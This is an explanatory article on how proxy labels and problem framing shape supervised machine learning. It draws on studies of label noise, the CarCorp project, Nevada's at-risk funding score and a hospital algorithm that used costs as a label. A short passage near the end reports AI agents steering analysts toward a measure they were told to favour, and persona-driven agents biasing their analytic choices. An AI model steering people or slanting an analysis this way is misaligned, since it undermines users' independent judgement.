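# Labels as proxies in supervised machine learning: who defines them, who applies them, and how the problem is framed

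## What a label is and what it stands for

Supervised machine learning methods learn to make predictions from examples that already include an answer. Each example pairs a description of something, such as an email, a photograph or a patient's record, with a value, called the label, that somebody or something has attached to it. A learning program searches for a rule that reproduces the labels from the descriptions, and people then apply the rule to new, unlabeled cases. Practitioners call the task classification when the labels are categories and regression when they are numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature.

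A label is often not quite what people want to know. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients may train a model on what each patient cost last year, because it has the bills but no direct measure of sickness. How closely the label matches sickness depends on what the hospital set out to predict, who chose the label and who applied it.

### Learning from labelled examples

In a spam filter, each email is one example. Its features are the properties the program can use, such as which words occur, how many links the email contains, and whether the sender is in the recipient's address book. Its label is "spam" or "not spam", which a computer stores as 1 or 0. During training, the program adjusts the model so that its outputs match the labels as often as possible. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the usual measure of error, which is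 the fraction of examples where the model's output differs from the label. A model whose output differs from the label on 30 of 1,000 emails has an error of 3%.

A low error on the training emails proves little, since a large enough model can memorise them. Developers therefore set some labelled emails aside before training, run the finished model on them, and report the test accuracy, which is the share of these held-out emails where the model's output matches the label. This is a good check on memorisation, but the held-out labels usually come from the same source as the training labels, so they tend to have the same faults.

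Diochnos uses "risk" for a model's error against correct labels and "disagreement rate" for its error against labels that may be faulty. Most of the test errors that developers report are disagreement rates in this sense.

### The target and its proxy

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the target construct, Y*, which is what decision-makers care about, from the proxy label, Y, which is the recorded label that a model predicts in its place. The paper's examples of a construct and its proxy include medical need and the cost of care, recidivism and re-arrest, creditworthiness and loan default, and job performance and a supervisor's review.

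Sometimes nobody can observe Y* at all. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives true criminal behaviour as an example, and contrasts it with detailed health needs, which people could assess but for practical reasons do not. The difference matters for repairing a label, because researchers with funding can assess the health needs of at least a sample of patients and compare Y with Y* directly.

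Guerdan and colleagues split the building of a model into two steps. In the measurement step, developers choose a stand-in for Y*, often whatever column the dataset already has. Past data do not include Y*, so developers have to assume how the stand-in relates to it rather than learn this from the data. In the prediction step, they fit a model that predicts the stand-in from the features. Accuracy on held-out examples tests only the prediction step.

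Suppose a mail provider wants to detect emails that the recipient never asked for (Y*), and uses as its label whether the recipient pressed the "report spam" button (Y). Of 1,000 held-out emails, 300 are unsolicited. Recipients report 240 of these and miss 60 that are well disguised. They also report 40 newsletters that they signed up for but no longer want. A model that predicts every button press correctly has a test accuracy of 100%, but it is wrong about Y* on 100 emails, so its accuracy in predicting Y* is 90%. A model that predicted Y* perfectly would score only 90% on the same test, so a developer who chose between them by test score would pick the worse model.

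Social scientists have long had terms for the problem with the spam button. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought two of these terms, construct validity and reliability, into the study of computational systems. Construct validity is, roughly, how well a measure captures the construct it is meant to capture. Reliability is whether similar inputs give similar results, such as at different times. They cite a case of poor reliability in which a scoring model based on changes in pupils' test results gave a New York City teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A measure can be reliable and still have poor validity. If the same people press the spam button on the same newsletters every week, the label is repeatable but still misses the disguised spam. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and say a project has to gather several kinds of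 evidence for it.

### Random and systematic errors

Repeated ruler measurements of a person's height scatter around the true value, so their average comes close to it. Jacobs and Wallach contrast this with the heights people give on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles would therefore give a very precise estimate that is too high.

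Labels behave in the same two ways, and for random errors there is an exact result. Suppose every label, independently of everything else, has a probability η (eta) of being the wrong one of two, with η below one half. Let R be a model's true error. The model disagrees with the recorded label in two situations: the label is right and the model is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)R, or the label is wrong and the model is right, which has probability η(1 − R). So

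disagreement rate = (1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R.

Since 1 − 2η is positive, the disagreement rate rises with R. Diochnos explains that expected disagreement with the faulty labels therefore ranks models in the same order as true error, although the measured error rates shift. With η at 10%, a perfect model appears to have an error of 10%, and a model with a true error of 5% appears to have 14%.

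One label in ten was also wrong in the mail example, but there the perfect model lost because the errors followed the content of the emails. Unlike random errors, which a model cannot learn to predict, these fell on disguised spam and stale newsletters, and a model can learn to recognise both.

Random errors mainly increase the amount of data needed. For a finite set of candidate models, Diochnos gives a number of examples that is sure to suffice. This number grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is now the highest error rate that the developer allows for. Allowing for a 40% error rate makes it 25 times as large as it would be with no errors.

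Experiments with neural networks show a similar contrast. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Its accuracy was 95.30% with clean labels and still 85.35% when half the training labels were wrong at random. Classifiers were less robust when Peng and Jin corrupted the labels systematically. Much of the resilience to random errors arises because the right label is still the most common one. The right class keeps 50% of the labels, while the other half is spread over nine wrong classes at under 6% each. If the errors all pointed to one wrong class, that class would have as many labels as the right one. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, random errors at the same rate did no visible harm. Accuracy rose slightly, from 73.8% to 74.8%, which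 Peng and Jin attribute to the extra computation in their training set-up. More data can compensate for random errors, but not for systematic ones, which recur in the added data.

Human labellers make both random and systematic errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats each label as a true value plus an error. It splits the error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator (the person who labels it) and momentary slips from causes such as tiredness. Only the slips are close to random. In one of the paper's examples, an annotator without medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false, and does so again on a second pass.

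### From an event to a label

In general, a real-world event leads to a record or text, and a labeller then uses that record or text to assign a label.

Suppose a railway cancels a commuter's train and she posts "Brilliant service again". She may be furious, or she may be pleased to miss a meeting. An annotator who knows nothing about the train later has to label the post "positive", "neutral" or "negative", and chooses "positive". The dataset stores the post and the label. Sentiment analysis, the automatic classification of text by feeling or opinion, often relies on labels produced this way. The cancelled train, the commuter's feeling, the wording of the post and the annotator's impression do not all agree here, so whether "positive" is an error depends on which of them is Y*. The label is correct if Y* is the literal meaning of the words, but wrong if Y* is how well the railway performed.

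Information can also be lost earlier in the chain. When a train is cancelled, most passengers usually post nothing about it, and those who do post are not a random sample. In official records, the trace may depend on something other than the trigger. For example, patients with the same past need for care but different access to it will probably have run up different costs, as Jacobs and Wallach note. The labeller can also be a billing system, a rule that counts clicks or another model. An outdoor thermometer has a short chain: the air warms, the sensor responds and the device stores a number.

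### The term "ground truth"

Practitioners call the labels they treat as correct, in training and in testing, the ground truth. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, describes the phrase's history. Its oldest sense is a fundamental truth. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of that sense is from an 1833 poem by Henry Ellison, and the dictionary suggests that the phrase may come from the German *Grundwahrheit*. The technical sense comes from remote sensing, the measurement of the Earth's surface from aircraft and satellites, and Woodhouse traced it to military reconnaissance. Documents in the CIA's archive use the term in January and February 1964. The earliest does not explain it, as if readers already knew it, but another defines it in a footnote as finding out the actual state of the surface in support of airborne sensors. A civilian conference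 volume followed in 1965. The phrase later came to mean any data that people consider accurate and reliable enough to calibrate a model, which is roughly its sense in machine learning.

In the original setting, somebody could at least in principle go to the place and look, but their observations could still be wrong. In a 1972 NASA report, Roger Hoffer pointed out that collection errors had sometimes made "ground truth" false, and he preferred the plainer term "surface observations". Woodhouse argues that people use "ground truth" to mean an "accepted reference value", and would have remote sensing stop using the phrase except in a few cases, such as crop mapping, where it may have some validity.

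The wording matters more because, according to Foody in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, people typically forget the qualification when they read accuracy figures. He writes that analysts implicitly assume the reference data are perfect, which is rarely true, and that errors in those data can make the apparent accuracy very different from the real accuracy.

### Four decisions behind a ground truth

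Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that every ground truth results from decisions that could have gone otherwise. They name four:

- where, when and whom to observe;
- how to observe, meaning which features to record;
- who defines the set of labels;
- who applies the labels to the observations.

The ground truth for a task depends on how its labels are defined. In one catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars, a crater counted as fresh only if there was an image of the spot without the crater and a later image with it. A recent crater in a place with no earlier image would therefore count as "not fresh", however new it looked.

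Högberg and colleagues illustrate the second with MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. In the 1990s its makers shrank the images from 128 by 128 to 28 by 28 pixels because the computers of the day could not handle larger ones. Thousands of classifiers therefore take images of that size, and anyone who wants to use one on a modern scan has to shrink the scan first.

In another Mars project, a model's accuracy depended on how the labels were defined. Researchers trained it to sort the surface into 14 types of terrain, and it was 74% accurate. When they grouped the same pixels into 5 broader types and trained again, accuracy rose to 92%. The task had become easier, so the higher figure is not evidence that the model was better at identifying Martian terrain. Which set of labels is better depends on whether the people choosing a rover's landing site need the distinctions that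 the broader types drop.

About 49,000 paid workers in 167 countries applied ImageNet's labels by checking whether a given thing was present in a picture. The project kept images on which enough workers agreed, assuming that such a varied group would understand the pictures and the concepts in the same way.

All four decisions presuppose a problem frame, that is, somebody's view of which inputs, outcomes and people the task includes in the first place.

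### Are some labels simply facts?

Högberg and colleagues argue that even direct measurement involves choosing an instrument, a resolution, a place, a frequency and the categories to attach. Other choices would have produced a different dataset. They are replying to the view that datasets are the best available representations of natural facts. This is a version of the objection that the human part is overstated here, since someone who reads 21.4 degrees off a thermometer has not constructed anything.

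Labels differ in how much they depend on people's choices. Moving a thermometer from shade into sun changes the reading by some degrees, but once people have agreed on the place and time, two working thermometers will give nearly the same reading, whoever reads them. Choices matter more when a project turns the reading into a category. If a clinic labels everyone at 38.0 degrees or above as feverish, a patient at 37.9 is not labeled feverish, but a lower cut-off could change that label even though the patient's temperature is the same.

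Jacobs and Wallach compare height with socioeconomic status. Measuring height raises a few questions, such as whether shoes count and how to measure someone who uses a wheelchair, but people can usually settle them for a given purpose. Measuring socioeconomic status raises many more. Income is the simplest proxy, but it ranks a wealthy artist with low earnings too low, and adding wealth, education and occupation requires deciding how much weight to give each factor.

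Annotators who agree completely on procedure may still disagree about whether a comment is toxic. Chew and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume a single shared truth when recognising digits or objects, but doubtful for toxicity or sentiment, where annotators can hold different readings that are each stable and defensible. In their example, one annotator marks "You're being ridiculous" as offensive on two occasions, another marks it as not offensive both times, and each stands by the answer afterwards.

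The reply therefore holds for every label but matters much more for some than for others. The position paper's full title contrasts human construction with objective truth, but the paper's own crater example doesn't fit that contrast very well. Högberg and colleagues write that some fresh craters were probably labelled "not fresh". That is an error only if the date of an impact doesn't depend on which photographs exist. People chose the definition of "fresh", but there was still a fact about when each impact happened that the labelling could be wrong about, and older photographs of the same ground would correct some of the mistakes. It is far less clear that there is any such fact about whether something is "toxic". A project that hires a thousand more annotators may learn a lot about how readers differ without getting any closer to a single right answer.

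## Deciding what to predict, and who decides

Most supervised models predict a single column of a table. The people who commission them usually start with a much vaguer aim, such as finding good employees or helping struggling students, and somebody has to turn that aim into the column. This is called the framing problem, though the term has no single standard definition and many researchers say "problem formulation" instead. It is unrelated to the "frame problem" of logic-based AI, which concerns how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged.

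*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants to hire personable sales staff. The employer has no good way to measure this quality, so they settle for sales figures, which are easier to monitor, and the task becomes predicting applicants' sales. Whoever makes that choice decides much of what the system will do before anyone trains a model. Even an accurate model will give a low rank to an applicant who would treat customers well but sell little.

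The same institution can pose different prediction problems about the same people. Passi and Barocas quote a journalist's account of how some American universities use financial aid. A university could give one needy student a $20,000 scholarship, or split the money among four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. If full tuition is $20,000 a year, those four would each pay $15,000 a year, for a total of $240,000 over four years. To attract them this way, the university needs a model that predicts how each applicant responds to price. If it instead wanted the most diverse class possible at a given graduation rate, it would need a model that predicts who will graduate.

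The choice of target also affects which groups a model treats worse. Passi and Barocas point out that a target may be more common in some groups than in others, or harder to predict for some groups from the available features. The target may also be recorded less accurately for some groups, as when police data are used as a proxy for crime. Accuracy on held-out examples will not reveal these errors.

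### What the frame leaves out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, distinguish three frames for the same model. Their example is pretrial risk assessment in the United States. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. In many places, a tool first scores the risk that the defendant will miss a court hearing, and sometimes also the risk of a new crime.

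In the algorithmic frame, developers take the features and labels as given and evaluate only how well the model's outputs match the labels. Here, that means checking whether high scores go to the defendants who missed hearings. In the data frame, developers might also question whether courts record missed hearings equally well for every group, or whether the label should separate people who fled from people who had no transport. The sociotechnical frame also includes the people and institutions around the model, such as the judge.

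Selbst and colleagues use the term "framing trap" for a failure to model the whole system over which a social criterion, such as fairness, is supposed to hold. A risk assessment tool gives the judge a score, but the judge's decision about detention is what matters to the defendant, and judges do not follow the scores consistently. Suppose a tool rates 30 of every 100 defendants as high risk in each of two groups, and the vendor advertises this as equal treatment. If judges detain everyone with a high score in the first group but only half of those in the second, the detention rates are 30% and 15%, even though the vendor's claim about the scores is still true.

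Other decision-makers also don't always follow a tool's recommendations. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for picking the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. The paper therefore treats the prediction, the decision and the final outcome as parts of one problem.

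Earlier decisions matter too, because they shaped the recorded outcomes. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) calls this decision dependency. In one of its settings, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide whether to send a report for investigation. They need to know how much danger the child would be in if nobody stepped in, but the records show only what happened after the worker's decision.

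Let X be the features of a case, Y the recorded outcome, and Y(0) the outcome if nobody intervenes. Ordinary training estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome among cases with features X, but the hotline worker needs E[Y(0) | X]. Suppose 100 reports look alike on paper. Workers screened in 80 of them, and 8 of those children were reported again within six months. They screened out the other 20, and 8 of those children were also reported again. The recorded rate is 16%, but the rate without intervention is 40%. A model trained on all 100 would make these children look fairly safe because most of them were investigated and investigation reduced their risk.

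One remedy is to train only on the cases workers screened out. This works if the features capture everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if workers screened out at least some cases of every kind. The first condition fails if workers heard something worrying on the phone but didn't record it. Even if both conditions hold, a new report is only a proxy for harm.

### How one company's target changed

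Data science teams seldom choose a target in one step. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* draws on six months in 2017 that one of its two authors spent working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. It follows a project at a subsidiary it calls CarCorp, which collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit or little credit history. CarCorp sells these "leads" to car dealers, and its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

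Staff disagreed about what lead quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. The business team did agree that a good lead brought the dealer business, and narrowed this down to whether the dealer could finance the person. Since dealers had different rules, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve a loan.

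The data scientists then found that few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. Dealers had little reason to share this. CarCorp did have credit scores for about 100,000 people, roughly a tenth of its leads, and the business team asked whether a model could predict scores for the rest. The scores CarCorp had were approximate ranges from other firms, because American law did not let it obtain exact scores without each person's consent. The ranges also overlapped, so one firm might use 476–525 and another 451–500.

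The team took business analysts' suggestion to predict only whether a person's score was above or below 500. According to market research and word of mouth, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of a loan. But a great many records were in the 476–525 range, where the models did at best slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data by postcode did not help, and the team decided against buying commercial data because it couldn't tell whether the data would be useful without paying for them first. The project stopped two months later.

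By the end, a credit score above 500 stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for whether a person could get finance, which stood in for the quality of the lead. Each step had a practical reason, but the steps changed who would benefit. Almost everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer under the matching version, while people with scores below 500 might reach none under the 500 rule, even if dealers had lent to people like them before. However, the matching version would have learned the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudice in them. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is obviously fairer.

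The team never openly debated the question. Data, cost and the type of task drove the changes, and the new target also altered how people thought about the aim. When a business analyst later explained why the project had failed, he talked about how hard it is to tell one low credit score from another but did not mention how hard it had been to define a good lead.

This is one project at one company, although Passi and Barocas say they saw similar dynamics in several others there.

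### How data scientists choose a target

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists for *Measurement as Bricolage*, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had chosen targets in past projects. The participants mostly made do with whatever was at hand ("bricolage" in French), starting from data that somebody else had already collected and trying one target after another.

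They balanced five criteria:

- validity, or how well the target captures the construct;
- predictive performance;
- simplicity, which includes whether they could explain the target to colleagues;
- portability, or how easily the definition carries over to other places and institutions;
- the resources needed to build and maintain it.

When criteria conflicted, participants often compromised on validity. Several had a fixed minimum for predictive performance, and one would proceed only if the model's AU-ROC reached 0.7. AU-ROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Nobody had a comparable minimum for validity, which no single number captures. Another participant had a model of student "engagement" that combined several outcomes and was probably more valid, but engineers and product managers distrusted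 it whenever it contradicted their views about a new feature. The participant went back to a single outcome seen as "hard data".

When a target failed on one of the criteria, participants used five strategies, to which Guerdan and colleagues give names.

- Piggybacking means reusing a formulation from an earlier project. One participant proposed to predict whether university applicants would get a grade average above 3.0, because other admissions teams had done so.
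- Composing means combining several outcomes. To measure "academic work ethic", a participant predicted students' grades from their test scores and looked at the difference. Students whose grades were lower than predicted counted as having a poor work ethic.
- Swapping means changing to another outcome. A participant who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function.
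- Bridging means using a cheap measure in place of an expensive one and checking it against the expensive one where possible. A participant at an online maths platform estimated pupils' reading ability from an early lesson, then compared the estimates with reading tests from the few schools that had them.
- Refining means adjusting the definition in small steps. A participant and a vet revised the rules for labelling animal diseases 20 to 30 times, looking each time for animals that the rules had put in the wrong category.

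The switch to kidney function shows that a target can become easier to predict merely because it overlaps with the features. The features included kidney biomarkers closely related to the project's definition of the new outcome, so the model may have been partly predicting one kidney measurement from another. The participant accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method, but said it would have mattered more in a clinic.

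The work-ethic measure may not reflect work ethic, since a student's grades can fall short of their test scores because of illness, a job or a strict teacher. The participant found some support for the measure. Students who scored low on it were more willing than others to copy homework, and the predictions also tracked who stayed on and graduated. But illness and a job could also make a student more likely to drop out, so the link with graduation doesn't show whether low scores reflect those circumstances or a lack of effort.

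### Who holds the power to define

At CarCorp, at least four parties shaped the target, and they wanted different things.

The client who commissions a model tends to optimise for the organisation's needs. CarCorp wanted dealers to renew their contracts, so it defined a good lead in terms of the dealers' business. Borrowers appear in the account only as leads.

Domain experts, such as vets, doctors and teachers, are more likely to ask whether the label is right for a case they know. In the interview study, a company that scored essays printed some out and asked employees who had been teachers to explain why an essay had received its mark. Such checking is slow, and an expert may find it hard to state a rule. The vets could recognise a diabetic dog but could not easily say which combination of database entries indicated diabetes.

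Data scientists need a target they can predict, and they are usually the ones who can say that a target is impossible. At CarCorp this amounted to a veto, since the matching version ended when the data scientists reported having too little data on dealers' decisions.

When a project reuses an institution's records, that institution has already decided what to record and why, even if it takes no part in the project's discussions. Hospitals, for example, record cost data for billing. CarCorp's affiliates chose the ranges for the credit scores, and the dealers chose not to report their approvals. Together, these choices ruled out most of the targets that CarCorp might have preferred.

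Language models now also affect what gets predicted, because analysts ask them to write prediction code and often leave the details open. Zhang and Coston gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a task description, a list of the variables and ten rows of data, and checked whether the code they wrote estimated the outcome that would occur without intervention. Without further guidance, six models tested in August 2026 never did so in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. The newer models did so in 78% of responses to a job-training task. Zhang and Coston suspect this is because the dataset is well known in research on causal effects.

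The newer models often mentioned the problem without fixing it. In 57% of their child-welfare responses, the explanation included a note that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code still trained on all the cases. Many of these responses did warn that the predictions were not for children left without services. When the prompt included a few plain sentences about what the intervention does and when people will use the predictions, the newer models wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 responses, while the older ones did so only a little over half the time. The newer models can mostly solve the problem once somebody has described the sociotechnical frame, but they do not reliably work out that frame from the data.

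People may not correct a model's choice either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which each expert analyst worked with an AI agent that researchers had randomly instructed to favour a particular outcome measure. Ninety-two percent of the analysts chose the measure their agent favoured.

There is also no single default for everyone to learn. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI coding agents the same stock-market data and the same six hypotheses, and the agents differed substantially in which measure they used. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI analysts worked on a question about immigration and welfare, and their choice of immigration measure affected the answer more than any other analytical choice. Agents with opposing personas tended to make choices that suited their persona's beliefs. Both studies concern research questions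 rather than training labels, but the agents faced the same kind of decision about what to count as the concept being measured.

### Defining first or making do

Social scientists have traditionally worked from the top down. A researcher who wants to measure mathematical ability defines it, designs a test and only then collects scores. Because the definition comes first, the data fit the question, and the definition can't change to suit whatever is easiest to predict.

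Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) observed this kind of drift in an experiment, reported in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*. They asked 48 people with some training in machine learning, mostly students, to choose a target for a model of how COVID-19 had harmed students' grades or mental health. Participants could use any one or two of ten survey answers, which gave 55 candidates. The software trained a model on each candidate within moments and reported the model's sensitivity, the share of positive cases it found. In some conditions, the software also recommended candidates based on predictive performance, relevance to the aim, or both.

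Participants who received no recommendations started with highly relevant targets and gradually moved to ones that were easier to predict. Their final choices had higher sensitivity but were less relevant than those of participants who could see a relevance score. Recommendations based only on performance had much the same effect.

Guo and colleagues picked survey answers for which relevance and performance conflicted, so the experiment cannot show how often the two conflict in real projects. They also calculated relevance with the same language-based score that some participants saw, which could have favoured those participants. But the pattern was the same when they used the participants' own judgements of relevance. It seems that people optimise the number they are shown, and a project that reports only accuracy will probably end up with a target that is easy to predict.

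Top-down reasoning also catches faults that do not show up in the data. One participant in the interview study had built a model to find patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. The participant then realised that doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already seemed ill, whereas the clinic would use the model on everybody. The team found no solution and abandoned the project.

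The first reason to make do with existing data is that most projects cannot collect more. As the same participant put it, "you can't create data that don't exist". Collecting new data also burdens the people who supply them. The participant at the maths platform would not have tested pupils more often even if that had been possible, because tests take up lesson time.

Some faults are hard to foresee but obvious once somebody looks at a model's output. The essay-scoring company used the standard accuracy measure in its field, and found that the model that did best on it almost never gave an essay the top mark. Some students rewrote their essays 30 or more times trying to get one. The company switched to a measure that left some chance of a perfect score. Guerdan and colleagues argue from cases like this that forcing data scientists to fix the target in advance would take away the trial and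 error they rely on.

Their evidence that making do works comes largely from experienced data scientists' descriptions of their own projects, several of which had low stakes. In the more convincing successes, the team could improvise because it had a better measure for at least some of the cases and could check its results against it. The reading estimates were believable because some schools had proper test scores, and the disease definitions improved because a vet could say which animals were really ill.

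Guerdan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a team sets a minimum standard for each criterion before it starts, then tries out targets freely. They found that participants in several projects had relaxed their standard of validity to gain simplicity or performance. For validity, the minimum will have to be partly a written judgement, such as "a doctor must agree with at least nine labels in ten". Given the results of Guo and colleagues, it would make sense to have it written by someone who hasn't yet seen which targets predict well.

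### Three ways to find struggling students

Nevada pays school districts extra for each pupil who counts as "at-risk", so it has had to define "struggling students" in a way that can be recorded as data. According to the Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*, the law defines at-risk pupils as the 20% of pupils who most need additional help to graduate, by measures that the State Board chooses. These measures may include whether a pupil is poor, might drop out, or falls below minimum academic standards.

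Poverty, attainment and dropping out could each be a target on its own. For poverty, a school can use direct certification, which automatically qualifies pupils for free or cheaper lunches if their family takes part in certain assistance programmes. For attainment, it can use the lowest of the four levels in the state's English test. For dropping out, Nevada uses the GRAD score, which the company Infinite Campus produces. Its model uses about 70 facts about a pupil, including marks, attendance and behaviour, to predict how likely the pupil is to graduate on time. Pupils in the lowest fifth of scores count as at risk.

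*Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) reports how much these groups overlapped in 2023/24. The table gives its percentages as numbers per 100 pupils.

| Target | Pupils it flags | Of these, also flagged by GRAD score | Flagged by GRAD score but missed by this target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAD score in the lowest fifth | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Poverty (direct certification) | 42 | 15 | 5 |
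| Lowest level in English | 33 | 12 | 8 |

The English figures are approximate because they assume that a fifth of the pupils tested were at risk, the same share as in the whole state. A looser measure of poverty, eligibility for free or reduced-price lunches by any route, would include 82% of pupils and so barely distinguish between them.

A girl who reads well and attends every day, but whose family receives food assistance, would probably appear only on the poverty list. A boy from a comfortable home who has stopped coming to school may appear only on the GRAD list. A nine-year-old who attends every day but cannot follow a paragraph would appear on the English test list. The best list depends a good deal on how the school plans to use it. If the school has hired reading tutors, the test result is the obvious choice, since using the GRAD score would give the tutors some pupils who already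 read well.

The GRAD score is also vulnerable to decision dependency. Its training data came from earlier pupils, some of whom presumably graduated because their schools helped them. Similar pupils could now get a high score and so miss out on that help.

The choice had large effects on funding. According to Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm to determine at-risk student*, the number of pupils the state considered at-risk fell from 288,000 in 2023 to about 63,000 in 2024, once it started using the score. Education Week (2024) reported that the extra funding was $3,137 for each pupil who qualified. In *A Quiet Regulatory Change Could Hurt Nevada's Most Vulnerable Students*, the advocacy group Educate Nevada Now had earlier worried that the state would choose a definition to fit its budget.

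It is hard to say who chose the cut-off. Lawmakers changed the definition so that the state could use the score, the State Board adopted it, and Infinite Campus built the model. The company's chief executive told Education Week that his firm was "not qualified" to recommend a cut-off for school funding, but Nevada used the company's percentiles anyway. Because the cut-off is a percentile, about a fifth of pupils will always fall below it, whether most children in the state are doing well or badly.

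Tanner and colleagues defend the score as more precise than a broad category such as poverty, assuming it predicts graduation accurately. They argue that a target tied to graduation will direct money towards graduation more effectively. They also found that the group of pupils it flagged changed more from year to year than it would have under direct certification, which makes it harder for schools to plan. New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* objects that the state has replaced economic need with a compound measure that is much less clearly defined.

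The two sides have different target constructs in mind, so a more accurate model would not settle their disagreement. Direct certification flags 27 pupils in every 100 whom the GRAD score leaves out. If the aim is on-time graduation and the score is accurate, most of these pupils do not need the money, but if the aim is to make up for poverty, the new definition wrongly excludes them.

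## Using a recorded outcome as the label

Many labels exist before anyone plans a machine learning project. Hospitals keep bills, police forces keep arrest records, child-welfare agencies log the calls they receive, and banks record which borrowers stopped paying. A developer who uses one of these records as the label needs no annotators and pays almost nothing for it.

Some recorded outcomes are events, such as a missed loan payment, while others are earlier human decisions. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives the example of St George's Medical School, which trained an admissions algorithm on its own past decisions. The school withdrew the algorithm because it had learned to screen out women and members of racial minorities.

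A record can also cover more than the target. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims, but fraud depends on what the claimant intended, which is hard to establish. According to Coston, the department instead used whether a claim contained an inaccuracy as the label, so honest mistakes counted the same as lies. Independent investigations later found that the department's algorithm made more errors for some groups than others, including groups defined by age and disability.

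### Medical costs as a label for medical need

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra primary-care appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. The health systems assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they use the software to predict need.

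Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had access to its inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes, although vendors usually keep such systems secret. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary-care patients between 2013 and 2015. The features came from one year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and costs, but not race. The label was each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked primary-care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

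The scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059, respectively.

At the same score, however, Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

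The scores could be fair on cost but unfair on health because the hospital spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Their care cost $1,801 less per year with the number of chronic conditions held constant, and $1,144 less with the specific illnesses held constant. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

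Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that some patients had trouble getting to a clinic or could not leave work or children, and that others distrusted doctors or received worse treatment from them. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

### A perfect predictor of the wrong outcome

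An invented example shows why a better model would not have helped. Suppose each chronic condition costs $1,000 a year to treat in group A but $700 in group B, because patients in group B get less treatment for the same illness. A programme admits every patient whose predicted costs are $3,500 or more, and its model predicts each patient's costs exactly.

| Chronic conditions | Cost in group A | Admitted? | Cost in group B | Admitted? |
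| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $3,000 | No | $2,100 | No |
| 4 | $4,000 | Yes | $2,800 | No |
| 5 | $5,000 | Yes | $3,500 | Yes |

Patients in group A qualify with four conditions, while patients in group B need five. If each group has 60 patients with four conditions and 40 with five, the programme admits 100 people from group A and 40 from group B. The model predicts its label without error, so more data or a better algorithm would not bring in the 60 excluded patients from group B.

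Removing group membership from the features would not identify them either. The features still include last year's bills, and a patient with four conditions who cost $2,800 last year will probably cost about $2,800 again.

Ranking patients by number of conditions would treat the groups alike. But if the programme has only 140 places, the 80 patients with five conditions would come first, leaving 60 places for the 120 patients with four. About half of the group A patients with four conditions would then lose their places.

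### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the gap by simulation. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new model would probably not change the share as much, because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which would not be available to a model in advance.

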